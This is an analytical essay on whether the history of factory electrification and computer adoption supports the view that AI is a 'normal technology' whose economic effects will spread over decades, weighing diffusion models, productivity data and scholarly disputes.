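# The history of technology adoption as evidence that AI is a normal technology

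## What the normal-technology view claims and what it takes from history

The normal-technology view is that artificial intelligence (AI) will matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and that its large effects will arrive over decades, slowly enough for governments and firms to handle them without drastic measures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Two weeks earlier, another group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research inside a laboratory until they far surpass human abilities within a few years. Commentators have contrasted the two ever since.

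Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with that scenario is partly about machines and partly about how quickly people and institutions adapt. They think this adaptation has its own pace, and their evidence comes from economic history, above all from the factories that took some forty years to make good use of electric power. What we can learn about AI from that history depends first on exactly what they claim.

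### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims when they say "AI is normal technology." They describe today's AI as a tool that people control. They predict that, for the foreseeable future, the economic and social transformation will be gradual, taking decades. They also recommend that people stay in control of AI, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a scientific breakthrough.

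Records of how long past technologies took to spread can support or undermine the prediction, but they are much less useful for judging the prescription, which depends on what one thinks of the alternatives. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy that reduces uncertainty and makes society resilient to shocks, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal. The prediction and the prescription also overlap, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change partly because they expect people to choose caution.

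Narayanan and Kapoor present their prediction as the median outcome, roughly the middle of the range of futures they consider plausible, and attach no probabilities to it. A "normal" technology can still have large effects. In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

Proponents of the normal-technology view compare AI to general-purpose technologies. Economists use the term for a technology that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a narrower invention. Output per hour grew faster while bulbs were spreading. Once everyone who wanted bulbs had them, growth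 fell back to its old rate, though from a permanently higher level. The effect of electricity as a whole lasted longer because people went on to use it in motors, appliances and new kinds of factory, each of which spread slowly. A general-purpose technology can therefore have a very large effect that arrives very late, so a delay does not show that the technology has failed.

### Four stages, and a speed limit at each

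Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. *Innovation* is building products and applications with those methods. *Adoption* is the decision by one person, team or firm to use a product. *Diffusion* is the social process by which use spreads, including the changes to organisations, laws and norms that widespread use requires. Narayanan and Kapoor adapted the scheme from diffusion-of-innovations theory and also drew on the work of Jeffrey Ding, who studies how the spread of technologies shifts power between countries.

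Software engineering is their worked example. Narayanan used it in the keynote and in slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, where he renamed the last two stages "early adoption" and "adaptation".

The argument begins with the language model. Researchers track progress here with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Narayanan says herding limits the speed of this progress, because researchers crowd onto the same few ideas and neglect others. This is the least convincing of his limits, at least for now. He says in the keynote that models are improving rapidly, and nothing later in his argument depends on their improving slowly.

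Programmers use AI models through code editors and coding agents built around them, and the limit on these products is the gap between capability and reliability. Suppose an agent scores 70% on a benchmark. It may solve the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a firm can give it those tasks without checking the results. Or it may fail unpredictably on any given task three times in ten, in which case somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen dramatically while reliability had gained only five or ten percentage points.

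Next, individuals become the first users, making simple apps for themselves. At this stage, the limits are how fast people learn and how cautious they are where mistakes are dangerous. Programmers went through this stage in public. Many started with "vibe coding", which means describing what you want and accepting more or less whatever the agent produces. They found that it worked poorly for software that customers depend on, and developed more disciplined methods.

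The last stage is the reorganisation of work. Narayanan, who says he is speculating, suggests that cheap code will make it senseless to write one program for a billion people. Each team would have software made for its needs, firms would build it in-house, and software companies might have no reason to exist. Organisational habits, laws and norms limit this stage. He says that it takes decades and that, as of July 2026, it had not really begun, even in software.

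A rough calculation shows why Narayanan emphasizes this stage. He estimates that coding and debugging made up about a third of a software engineer's work before coding agents. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. If agents eliminate the coding and debugging and everything else stays the same, the job takes two thirds of the time, so an engineer can do at most one and a half times as much work. Larger gains have to come from changing the other two thirds, which he thinks have not shrunk and may be growing.

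The stages also feed back into one another. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player after about three hours of training. Self-driving cars took some two decades, because engineers had to show that each improvement worked on real roads before they could collect the data for the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess. If so, slow adoption also slows invention, because developers have to wait for information they can get only from real use.

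### The S-shaped curve

Technologies usually diffuse along an S-shaped curve. Over time, the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt it.

The standard explanation is that people learn from other people. In the model that Frank Bass devised for consumer goods, F stands for the share of eventual users who have adopted so far, and the rate at which F grows is

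dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The factor (1 − F) is the share of people who have not yet adopted. The number p represents the influence on them from outside, through advertising or curiosity, and q represents the influence of existing users, which grows as F rises. Growth is slower early on, when there are few users to convince others, and late in the process, when few people are left to convince. It is fastest near the middle, when there are plenty of both.

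If p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 per year, values chosen only for illustration, about 1% of eventual users have adopted after one year, 14% after five, 59% after ten and 92% after fifteen. An observer in year three would see a small, rapidly growing group, and could not easily tell from that alone whether adoption would level off at a tenth of the population or at all of it.

The shape of the curve does not determine how long adoption takes. If p and q are both ten times larger, the same S takes eighteen months instead of fifteen years. The timescale therefore has to be measured, and *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), a modelling paper, finds few quantitative studies of AI's diffusion. One study it cites looked at administrators, faculty, staff and students at an American university, and found adoption running 2.34 times faster than the classical benchmarks. That is a real departure from the usual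 pace, but it comes from one campus, where people have more writing to do than most.

Another limitation of the S-curve is that it counts all adopters equally, whether they ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month or have rebuilt a business around it. Intensity of use (how much people use a technology once they have it) and the reorganisation of work have to be measured separately. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept a steep S-curve for AI and still expect the economic effects to take decades.

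### Slow impact from fast-improving methods

Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not depend on AI progress stalling. They restated it in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, shortly after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people and led some of them to look for a sceptical view to adopt. They wrote that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They extend this even to AI that improves itself.

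An example with invented figures illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a new method takes three years to develop, turning it into a product takes two more, the first users need five to learn it, and reorganising work takes thirty, for a total of forty years. If developing the method took no time at all, the process would still take thirty-seven years. On these assumptions, even unlimited gains in the speed of invention would hardly shorten the process.

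This argument holds only if learning to use AI and reorganising work around it take just as long when AI development speeds up. If more capable AI also shortens these stages, for example by fitting itself to the way an office already works, then faster development speeds up adoption too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system. A clinical trial needs patients and takes years, and a regulation stays in force until a government changes it. Improving a model's technical design doesn't directly change either, so their argument is strong for limits of this kind. It applies less clearly to some other limits they describe, such as unreliability or the difficulty of learning to use a tool, because better AI might ease those.

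The normal-technology thesis has always come with a qualification. A footnote in the September 2025 guide concedes that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which speed it up further. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan made the qualification part of his opening argument, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives. He also argued that even recursive self-improvement would not put everyone out of work at once, because the downstream barriers would remain. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and its tasks include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change limits the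 transformation more than progress in capabilities does.

### The 2025 restatement

The guide also gives a shorter version of the thesis, in which a long causal chain connects an increase in AI capability to an effect on society, and both benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. People therefore have many points at which to intervene and can worry less about how quickly capabilities grow. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology. They say that anyone who accepts this causal picture already holds the normal-technology view, whatever effects that person expects AI to have.

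Stated this way, the thesis is easy to accept, but it no longer includes a timescale. The causal account is consistent with the four stages taking forty years or three, so the claim that they will take decades needs evidence about how long each stage lasts. The statement about risks is also more open to dispute than the one about benefits, because a company can run a powerful system inside its own laboratory, with good or bad consequences, before any customer has access to it.

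Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which means making a capability available to users, from diffusion, which depends on people actually using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that deployment is faster than it was in the 1990s, when a household that wanted the internet had to wait for computers to get cheaper and connections to get faster, and had years to get used to the idea. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once. They think the loss of that delay has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and has made it feel dramatically faster because people now constantly have to decide whether to use new features.

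The guide also says that its economic and safety arguments don't overlap much. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A reader can consistently accept either argument and reject the other. A perfect record of slow adoption from the steam engine onwards would therefore support the economic argument but barely affect the one about control.

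### Which claims rest on history

The claims in the original essay, with a few that the authors have since spelled out, rest on quite different kinds of support.

| Kind of support | Claim | What Narayanan and Kapoor offer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic history | A general-purpose technology has its impact when applications spread through the economy, not when methods improve | Earlier general-purpose technologies; Ding's work on great powers |
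| Economic history | Reorganising work takes decades | Factory electrification |
| Economic history, with recent surveys | Technologies may not spread faster now than they used to | A comparison of generative AI with the personal computer, with allowance for price and hours of use |
| Economic history | Much of human work will become specifying tasks and controlling AI | The remaking of work in the Industrial Revolution |
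| Record of deployed AI | Where errors are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind innovation | Self-driving cars; a hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases |
| Record of deployed AI | Many people can adopt AI and still use it little | A survey from August 2024: 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours |
| Record of deployed AI, with judgment | Benchmark scores exaggerate practical usefulness | GPT-4's high bar-exam score, set against what lawyers actually do |
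| Judgment about what AI can do | In few important tasks can AI far outdo trained people with good tools | An argument that forecasting elections, for example, involves error that nobody can remove |
| Judgment about what AI can do | Self-improvement will not remove the outside limits | Clinical trials, regulation |
| Judgment about what AI can do | People can control AI without solving alignment | Monitoring, failsafes, narrow permissions, and the commercial cost of AI that misbehaves |

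The sorting is rough, and a few rows could move, but it shows that the estimate of decades for the whole economy rests on the history of earlier technologies. Generative AI has been a mass-market product only since late 2022, so its record cannot contain a thirty-year delay. At most, it can show whether generative AI has started out as earlier technologies did. Self-driving cars are the only AI case in the table with a long enough past to yield a figure in decades, but they are a single product that has to be safe on public roads, so they cannot supply a timescale for the whole economy.

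Claims about current systems also age quickly. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. Fifteen months later Narayanan described software engineers as particularly rapid adopters of coding agents, and had shifted the emphasis of his argument from what the agents could do to what the rest of the job still required. The next model release will not change the forty years that factories took to electrify. This stability is a large part of the historical evidence's appeal, and it is also why critics suspect that the evidence may be irrelevant.

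History shows how long past technologies took to spread, and the judgments about what AI can do are the reason for thinking those timescales still apply. Newman reduces the essay to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice not to abandon caution and take humans out of the loop. Neither is a finding of economic history, so someone could accept every date in the history of electrification and still reject both.

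The historical argument therefore depends on how slowly earlier general-purpose technologies were adopted, counting first use, heavy use and reorganised work separately, and on whether that slowness carries over to AI. People who expect rapid diffusion mostly do not dispute the history. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports their argument that AI could make the historical pattern obsolete if it can overcome its own deployment bottlenecks.

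## Case histories of factory electrification

Electricity probably first drove machinery in an American factory in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power, but heavy use took decades. In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. They passed half in about 1919, and manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly only in the following decade. The forty years that Narayanan and Kapoor cite run from the early 1880s to the 1920s.

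Two works made factory electrification a well-known case. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) used the reports of engineers and factory managers to reconstruct how plants distributed power internally. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the Stanford economic historian Paul David, connected electric motors to the productivity statistics and sought to explain why computers had not yet made economies more productive. David also reported that electricity lit about 3% of homes in 1899.

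### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A typical factory of the 1880s had one source of power, usually a steam engine. The engine turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these "line shafts" to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts and belts overhead ran from morning until night, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. Belts also ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, which could let fire spread.

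The first factories to use electric power replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts it had driven. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The mill benefited mainly because it could now draw power from a dam upriver. Work inside went on as before. Devine says manufacturers of the time did not see this as squeezing a new technology into an old framework. They already had shafts and belts and knew how to maintain them, and a motor improved the system while changing only its source of power.

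In the early 1890s some engineers began to use "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. One shop could stop while the others ran, and shops could face in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with belts. Factories that converted typically used 20 to 25% less coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

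The last step was a separate motor for each machine, which engineers called "unit drive". This usually cost more to install than using one motor for a group of machines. A group's motor had to meet only the average load, because the machines rarely all worked at full power together. With unit drive, each motor had to meet its own machine's maximum load, so the motors' combined capacity was often five to seven times as large.

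In return, owners could place machines in the order the work passed through them, move one machine without disturbing the others, and run overhead cranes where the shafting had been. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that factories could now spread out on a single storey, in lighter buildings whose walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into its existing building.

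An engineering professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 wrote that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The figure may be generous because it came from enthusiasts speaking to a technical society, but they agreed about where the gain came from. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

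### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Devine sets the spread of motors beside productivity in American manufacturing. Both productivity measures in this table take 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
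| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electricity went from almost nothing to more than half of factory power. Output per hour of labour grew slowly, and output per unit of capital fell. In the next ten years, electricity's share rose another 25 percentage points, and output per hour rose by 72%. Factories made nearly two thirds more in 1929 than in 1919, with about 5% fewer hours of labour and 8% more capital.

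Economists summarise such changes as growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

David and Wright found that the surge was widespread. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transportation equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the decade before. They compare this pattern to yeast, following the economist Arnold Harberger, who contrasted growth that rises everywhere, like dough with yeast in it, with growth that springs up in isolated spots, like mushrooms. Something must have been affecting nearly all of manufacturing, and electric power is an obvious candidate.

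David's own test compared industries. He looked at "secondary" motors, which drive machines inside the plant using current from a generator or a power company. Their spread is a rough guide to the spread of unit drive. In industries that added this motor capacity faster in the 1920s, productivity also tended to accelerate more. On this basis, David attributed about half of the sector's acceleration to the motors. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, reports that two leading estimates range from a quarter to a half of the decade's growth in total factor productivity.

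The comparison does not isolate the effect of motors, because an industry that builds many new factories also gets newer machines and better layouts, among other things. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe stopped with the First World War, and new laws then kept it low. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading, and Ford was deliberately open about them. David and Wright think these changes reinforced one another, because expensive labour was a reason to reorganise and electric power made reorganisation easier. That is plausible, but it makes the size of the surge with electricity alone hard to estimate.

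### Why factory owners waited

Factory owners had good reasons to keep a steam engine long after motors were available. In a hypothetical example, a mill's existing steam plant costs $100 a day to run. An electric plant would cost $85 a day to run and another $25 a day to pay off, for a total of $110, so the owner is right to keep the steam plant. With the same technology and prices, someone building a new mill would be right to choose electricity, because they would have to pay off whichever plant they chose. If a steam plant costs $20 a day to pay off, steam would cost the new mill $120 a day in total, compared with $110 for electricity.

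Evidence from North Carolina fits this reasoning. Damron assembled state records covering 714 cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. New mills adopted electricity first, and after 1915 they overwhelmingly opened with it. Of the 136 mills that entered the data after 1919, 19 did not use it. Three of those had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

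The older textile industry of New England changed more slowly. In 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills and 41% in Massachusetts. Some old equipment lasted far longer. A former employee of a Maine shoe factory told Devine that a motor turned the line shafts there until 1962.

Many owners also had no cheap electricity to buy. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on power that the factories generated themselves, which meant paying for a generating plant as well as the motors. Alternating current let power companies send electricity over long distances, and steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper to run. David and Wright also describe how power companies largely escaped regulation by individual towns and came under state regulators, which helped them build regional networks and raise capital. The real price of their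 electricity fell substantially only after 1914–17. By 1919, purchased power ran 57% of factory motor capacity.

Damron's records show how local the electricity supply was. Among North Carolina factories outside textiles, those within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Factories 30 to 70 kilometres away had no such advantage. Corporations were also much more likely than partnerships or sole owners to have electric power, mostly because they had more capital.

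Machine design also slowed electrification. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1901 they generally did not build tools that could connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their products, while one engineer insisted that the machines needed a complete redesign. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Many jobs also required changes of speed, which the cheaper alternating-current motors could not easily provide. This mattered less once factories moved towards specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speeds.

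It was also unclear which arrangement was best. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it difficult to choose between group drive and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions. Some power companies offered advice as well as electricity. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and provided the engineering work for free.

These obstacles differ in kind. Steam engines take time to wear out, power networks take years of construction and political bargaining, and engineers learn by trying things. Slow learning is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they say organisations adapt slowly, but waiting for a power line is not. Later researchers have argued that this wait explains more of the delay than David and Devine suggested.

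### The United States and Britain

David and Wright compared the American record with Britain's to find out what was peculiar to the United States. In the 1920s, Britain lost export markets and had an overvalued pound, while the United States escaped most of the trouble in the international economy.

Even so, productivity followed a similar pattern in both countries. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by about 0.6% a year before the First World War and 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. In both countries, the capital needed per unit of output began to fall after rising for decades. In Britain it fell in every manufacturing group, including growing ones such as vehicles, where old idle capacity could hardly explain the fall. British economic historians had already ranked electrification first among the causes.

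British factories electrified later than American ones. Britain had many small electricity suppliers and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. Once cheap power was available, British factories adopted it more quickly than American ones had, and by the end of the 1930s they had about as much electric drive. David and Wright see this as the advantage of a follower, which can copy a working system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Japan had a similar advantage and shortened its age of steam.

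Britain's gains were also much smaller than the American 5% a year. Real wages jumped in both countries, but labour productivity responded far more strongly in the United States. David and Wright suggest that American high schools were part of the reason. Employers wanted people who could read instructions and keep adapting to new routines, and they took a high-school education as a sign of this. In Britain the old apprenticeships were declining, and no comparable technical schooling replaced them. The two countries differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot test this explanation.

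The British half of the comparison is disputed. *New Technologies, Productivity, and Jobs* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) reports that Ristuccia and Solomou found no productivity gains from electricity over time in Britain, Germany, France or Japan, and none across industries in Britain. David and Wright had matched patterns in national statistics and relied on other historians to explain the cause. If Ristuccia and Solomou are right, cheaper power and new motors did not reliably raise productivity outside the United States, and the American surge owed more to local conditions than the usual account suggests.

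### Tests on mills and counties

David and Devine worked mostly with totals for whole industries, partly because the original census returns for individual factories from these years no longer exist. Two later studies, one by Damron and one by Fiszbein and colleagues, used finer data and found that electricity made factories more productive. Damron accepts the familiar view that the largest effects came late, but Fiszbein and colleagues date the gains earlier.

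Damron followed the same cotton mills over time, so the results are less likely to reflect well-run mills buying motors first. Electrified mills increased output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%, compared with mills that did not electrify. They used more power and more spindles per worker, but this explained little of the gain. As far as one can tell from the records, they did not make better cloth or run more night shifts. Damron concludes that the gain came mainly from rearranging the factory.

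In another comparison, mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills with none. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence for Devine's argument that attaching a motor to an old system achieves little. But it is weaker evidence than the 10% estimate because it compares different mills, and those that converted completely may have been better in other ways. Damron also did not observe the mills' layouts.

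The evidence from the mills is a problem for the larger claim about the 1920s. Manufacturing's total factor productivity rose by 76% in that decade. Even if every factory had gone from no electricity to full use during the decade and gained 9% from it, most of the rise would still need another explanation. More than half of factory power was already electric when the decade began.

Several factors could narrow the gap. Cotton may have gained less than other industries, and Damron found larger increases in output per worker among the non-textile factories that could be followed from 1915 to 1920. The method also leaves out improvements that reached all mills at once, and it doesn't distinguish mills with one big motor from mills with hundreds of small ones. Still, crediting electricity with half of the surge requires assuming that these omissions are large.

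Fiszbein and colleagues examined when electricity raised productivity, using figures on industries in America's largest cities between 1890 and 1940. Some industries had always needed more power than others, and cheap electricity at first came mainly from hydroelectric plants, which could not yet send it far. If electricity raised productivity, power-intensive industries should have gained the most, relative to other industries, in places near such a plant. The study compares industries in the same place and places for the same industry, so a city's general prosperity or an industry's general growth does not distort the result.

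By 1900, an industry with high power needs (at the 75th percentile) had gained about 4% in output per worker over one with low needs (at the 25th) if there was a hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres. The advantage grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no advantage in 1880, before factories had electricity. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, as earlier work had done, the gains seemed to arrive in 1930 or 1940. They conclude that electricity raised productivity quickly where it was cheap, and that the long national delay came largely from the price of power in most other places. *Powering Up Productivity*, a revised version of the paper, adds that organisational changes also followed quickly.

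The evidence for 1900 is weaker than the evidence for 1920. The researchers located the hydroelectric plants from a 1912 map, so some may not have been running in 1900. When they used only the 44 stations recorded in the census by 1900, the results were much noisier, and they claimed gains only from 1920. Another difficulty is that the advantage stopped growing after 1920, just as productivity surged across the country. Perhaps cheap power had reached everyone else by then and they were gaining too, or perhaps much of the surge had other causes.

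Even on the cautious reading, gains were clear by 1920, which is earlier than in the familiar account. If factories with cheap electricity could reorganise and benefit within a decade or two, managers and workers were not as slow to adapt as the delay in the national figures suggests.

### Where to start the clock

The length of the delay therefore depends on where one starts counting. The surge began about 36 years after the first motor in a factory, but only a few years after purchased power became cheap. British factories needed roughly a decade to catch up once construction of the national grid began. The same history could support any estimate from ten to forty years for how long firms take to reorganise around a new technology. For AI, the lower figures deserve more attention than they usually get, since most offices already have the computers and connections they would use to access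 it. The higher figures are more relevant where the old equipment, or the old way of working, still works well enough.

David and Wright warned against treating electrification as a timetable for other technologies. They noticed that secondary motors spread between 1899 and 1914 at almost exactly the rate at which computers later spread through American business equipment, but thought the match was more likely a coincidence than a sign of shared causes. How quickly a technology spreads depends on future decisions by companies and governments, just as American power companies had depended on a change in who regulated them. They said electrification could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge was coming.

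A year later David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, still held that putting new equipment, skills, organisations and rules in place typically takes decades. He added that productivity gains are not guaranteed, because firms can spend years on arrangements they later abandon. Electrification is a poor guide to how often that happens, since historians study it closely because it succeeded.

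More cases help show whether electrification was typical only if researchers choose them for reasons other than fame. In *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, Edquist and Henrekson (2006) examined steam, electricity and computing and found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth in all three. This makes electrification seem less unusual, but steam and computing are also famous for changing the world.

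## Computing and the productivity paradox

David studied electric motors because he wanted to explain a puzzle about computers. By the late 1980s American businesses had been buying computers for more than thirty years, yet productivity was growing far more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Solow wrote in a July 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

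*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) gives the figures behind Solow's remark. From 1948 to 1973, American output per hour of work grew by 2.9% a year, fast enough to double in 24 years. After 1973 it grew by 1.1% a year, a rate at which doubling takes 63 years. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9% a year to 0.2%.

Why productivity growth fell after 1973 is a separate puzzle from why computers failed to lift it again. Zvi Griliches, an economist who specialised in measuring productivity, thought the fall was a real problem but "not a computer problem". He seems to have been right, because the fall was abrupt and happened in most industrial countries, whereas computers spread gradually.

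### Accounting for the computer's share of growth

Growth accounting, a method that Solow himself developed in the 1950s, divides the growth of output among its sources. With computers separated from other capital, the equation is

g(Y) = a·g(C) + b·g(K) + c·g(L) + g(A).

Here g is annual growth, Y is output, C is computer capital, K is all other capital and L is labour. The weights a, b and c are these inputs' shares of total income. The last term, g(A), is growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that the growth in inputs doesn't account for.

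Computer hardware and software earned a small share of national output, which explains much of the paradox. David reports the economist Daniel Sichel's figures for 1987 to 1993. Hardware grew by about 17% a year, extremely fast for any kind of capital, but earned only about 0.9% of national output. It therefore added about 0.15 percentage points (17% of 0.9) to yearly growth. Software grew by 15% and earned 0.7%, which added another 0.11 points. At those growth rates, hardware and software together would have had to earn about 6% of national output to add one full point.

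Two other teams whose work Triplett reviews got similar results. One also tried assuming that computers were unusually profitable, which raised their contribution only from about 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4. Computers were conspicuous in the 1980s, but they made up about 2% of the capital stock.

This explains why computers did not make output grow much faster but, as David pointed out, not why total factor productivity growth nearly disappeared. When computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them in place of other inputs. Each worker then produces more per hour because each has more equipment, but total factor productivity doesn't change. It rises when firms get more from the same inputs, for example by organising work better. The economist Kevin Stiroh found that in the industries that used computers heavily, computers raised output per hour but not total factor productivity.

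Official statistics may have missed some output as finance, trade and other services grew, because output in these sectors is hard to measure, but this seems to explain only a small part of the productivity slowdown. David reports a calculation based on Griliches's data in which the shift towards these sectors accounts for less than 12% of the slowdown. Triplett also guessed that errors in measuring services were too small to resolve the paradox.

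Triplett and David disagreed about new products, whose benefits official price indexes tend to miss. Triplett noted that the average American grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994, so variety had grown at a slower rate in the computer age. David replied that stores were also replacing products faster. He roughly estimated that new products rose from about 9% of the stock in 1975 to 46% in 1992. If so, statisticians were missing more than before, though missing a new flavour of breakfast cereal may make little difference to the national accounts.

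### The surge and the second slowdown

Productivity growth began to recover in the mid-1990s. *Did the U.S. Have a New Economy?* (Triplett, 2001) reported that growth in output per hour nearly doubled after 1995, from the 1.4% a year it had averaged since 1973. The recovery lasted about a decade. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) put growth at more than 2.8% a year in the ten years to 2005 and half that afterwards. The table's later figures for total factor productivity come from *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018). The series are not identical, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

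| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year | Growth in total factor productivity, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1973 to the mid-1990s | 1.1 to 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Mid-1990s to 2004–05 | over 2.8 | 1.6 |
| From 2005 to the late 2010s | about 1.4 | 0.4 |

Computers clearly contributed to the surge. Bosworth and Triplett (2001), in *What's New About the New Economy?*, found that American businesses were accumulating capital more than twice as fast as at the start of the 1990s, and that information equipment and software made up an overwhelming part of the increase. Workers with more equipment produce more per hour, as the growth accounting equation implies.

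The rise in total factor productivity may partly reflect firms learning to use their computers, but some of it came from making computers. Official statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a manufacturer whose machines become twice as powerful at the same cost has doubled its measured output. David thought this adjustment had greatly raised the measured productivity of the computer industry, and had lifted that of manufacturing as a whole as the industry grew. This part of the rise is not evidence that insurance offices or warehouses had changed how they worked.

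Productivity growth also slowed outside the United States after 2005. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) describes slower growth across the advanced economies, despite major advances in technology.

### Computers and reorganisation inside firms

Researchers needed data on individual firms, rather than national totals, to see whether the firms that gained from computers were the ones that reorganised. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compared the growth of each firm's computer capital with the growth of its output and productivity, using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers contributed about as much as a normal investment over one year, and up to five times as much over five to seven years.

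Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that computers had a larger measured effect on firms' productivity over seven-year comparisons than over one-year comparisons. The length of the comparison would not matter if computers delivered their full benefit immediately, so they concluded that firms were making other, slower investments alongside the machines. This is the best measurement of an organisational delay in the history of computing, but the pattern has other possible explanations. Errors in recording how many computers a firm has distort one-year changes more than seven-year changes, which makes the short-run effect look too small. A firm might also have hired better managers, who then bought computers and improved everything else.

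David reviewed studies by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, some written with Timothy Bresnahan, that provide evidence about the slower investments. Firms with many computers also tended to have better-educated workers, run training programmes and reorganise. When the researchers took these differences into account, most of the unusually high return on computers disappeared, so that return had come largely from skilled workers and new ways of working. Nathalie Greenan and Jacques Mairesse found much the same among French manufacturers when they allowed for the quality of the workforce.

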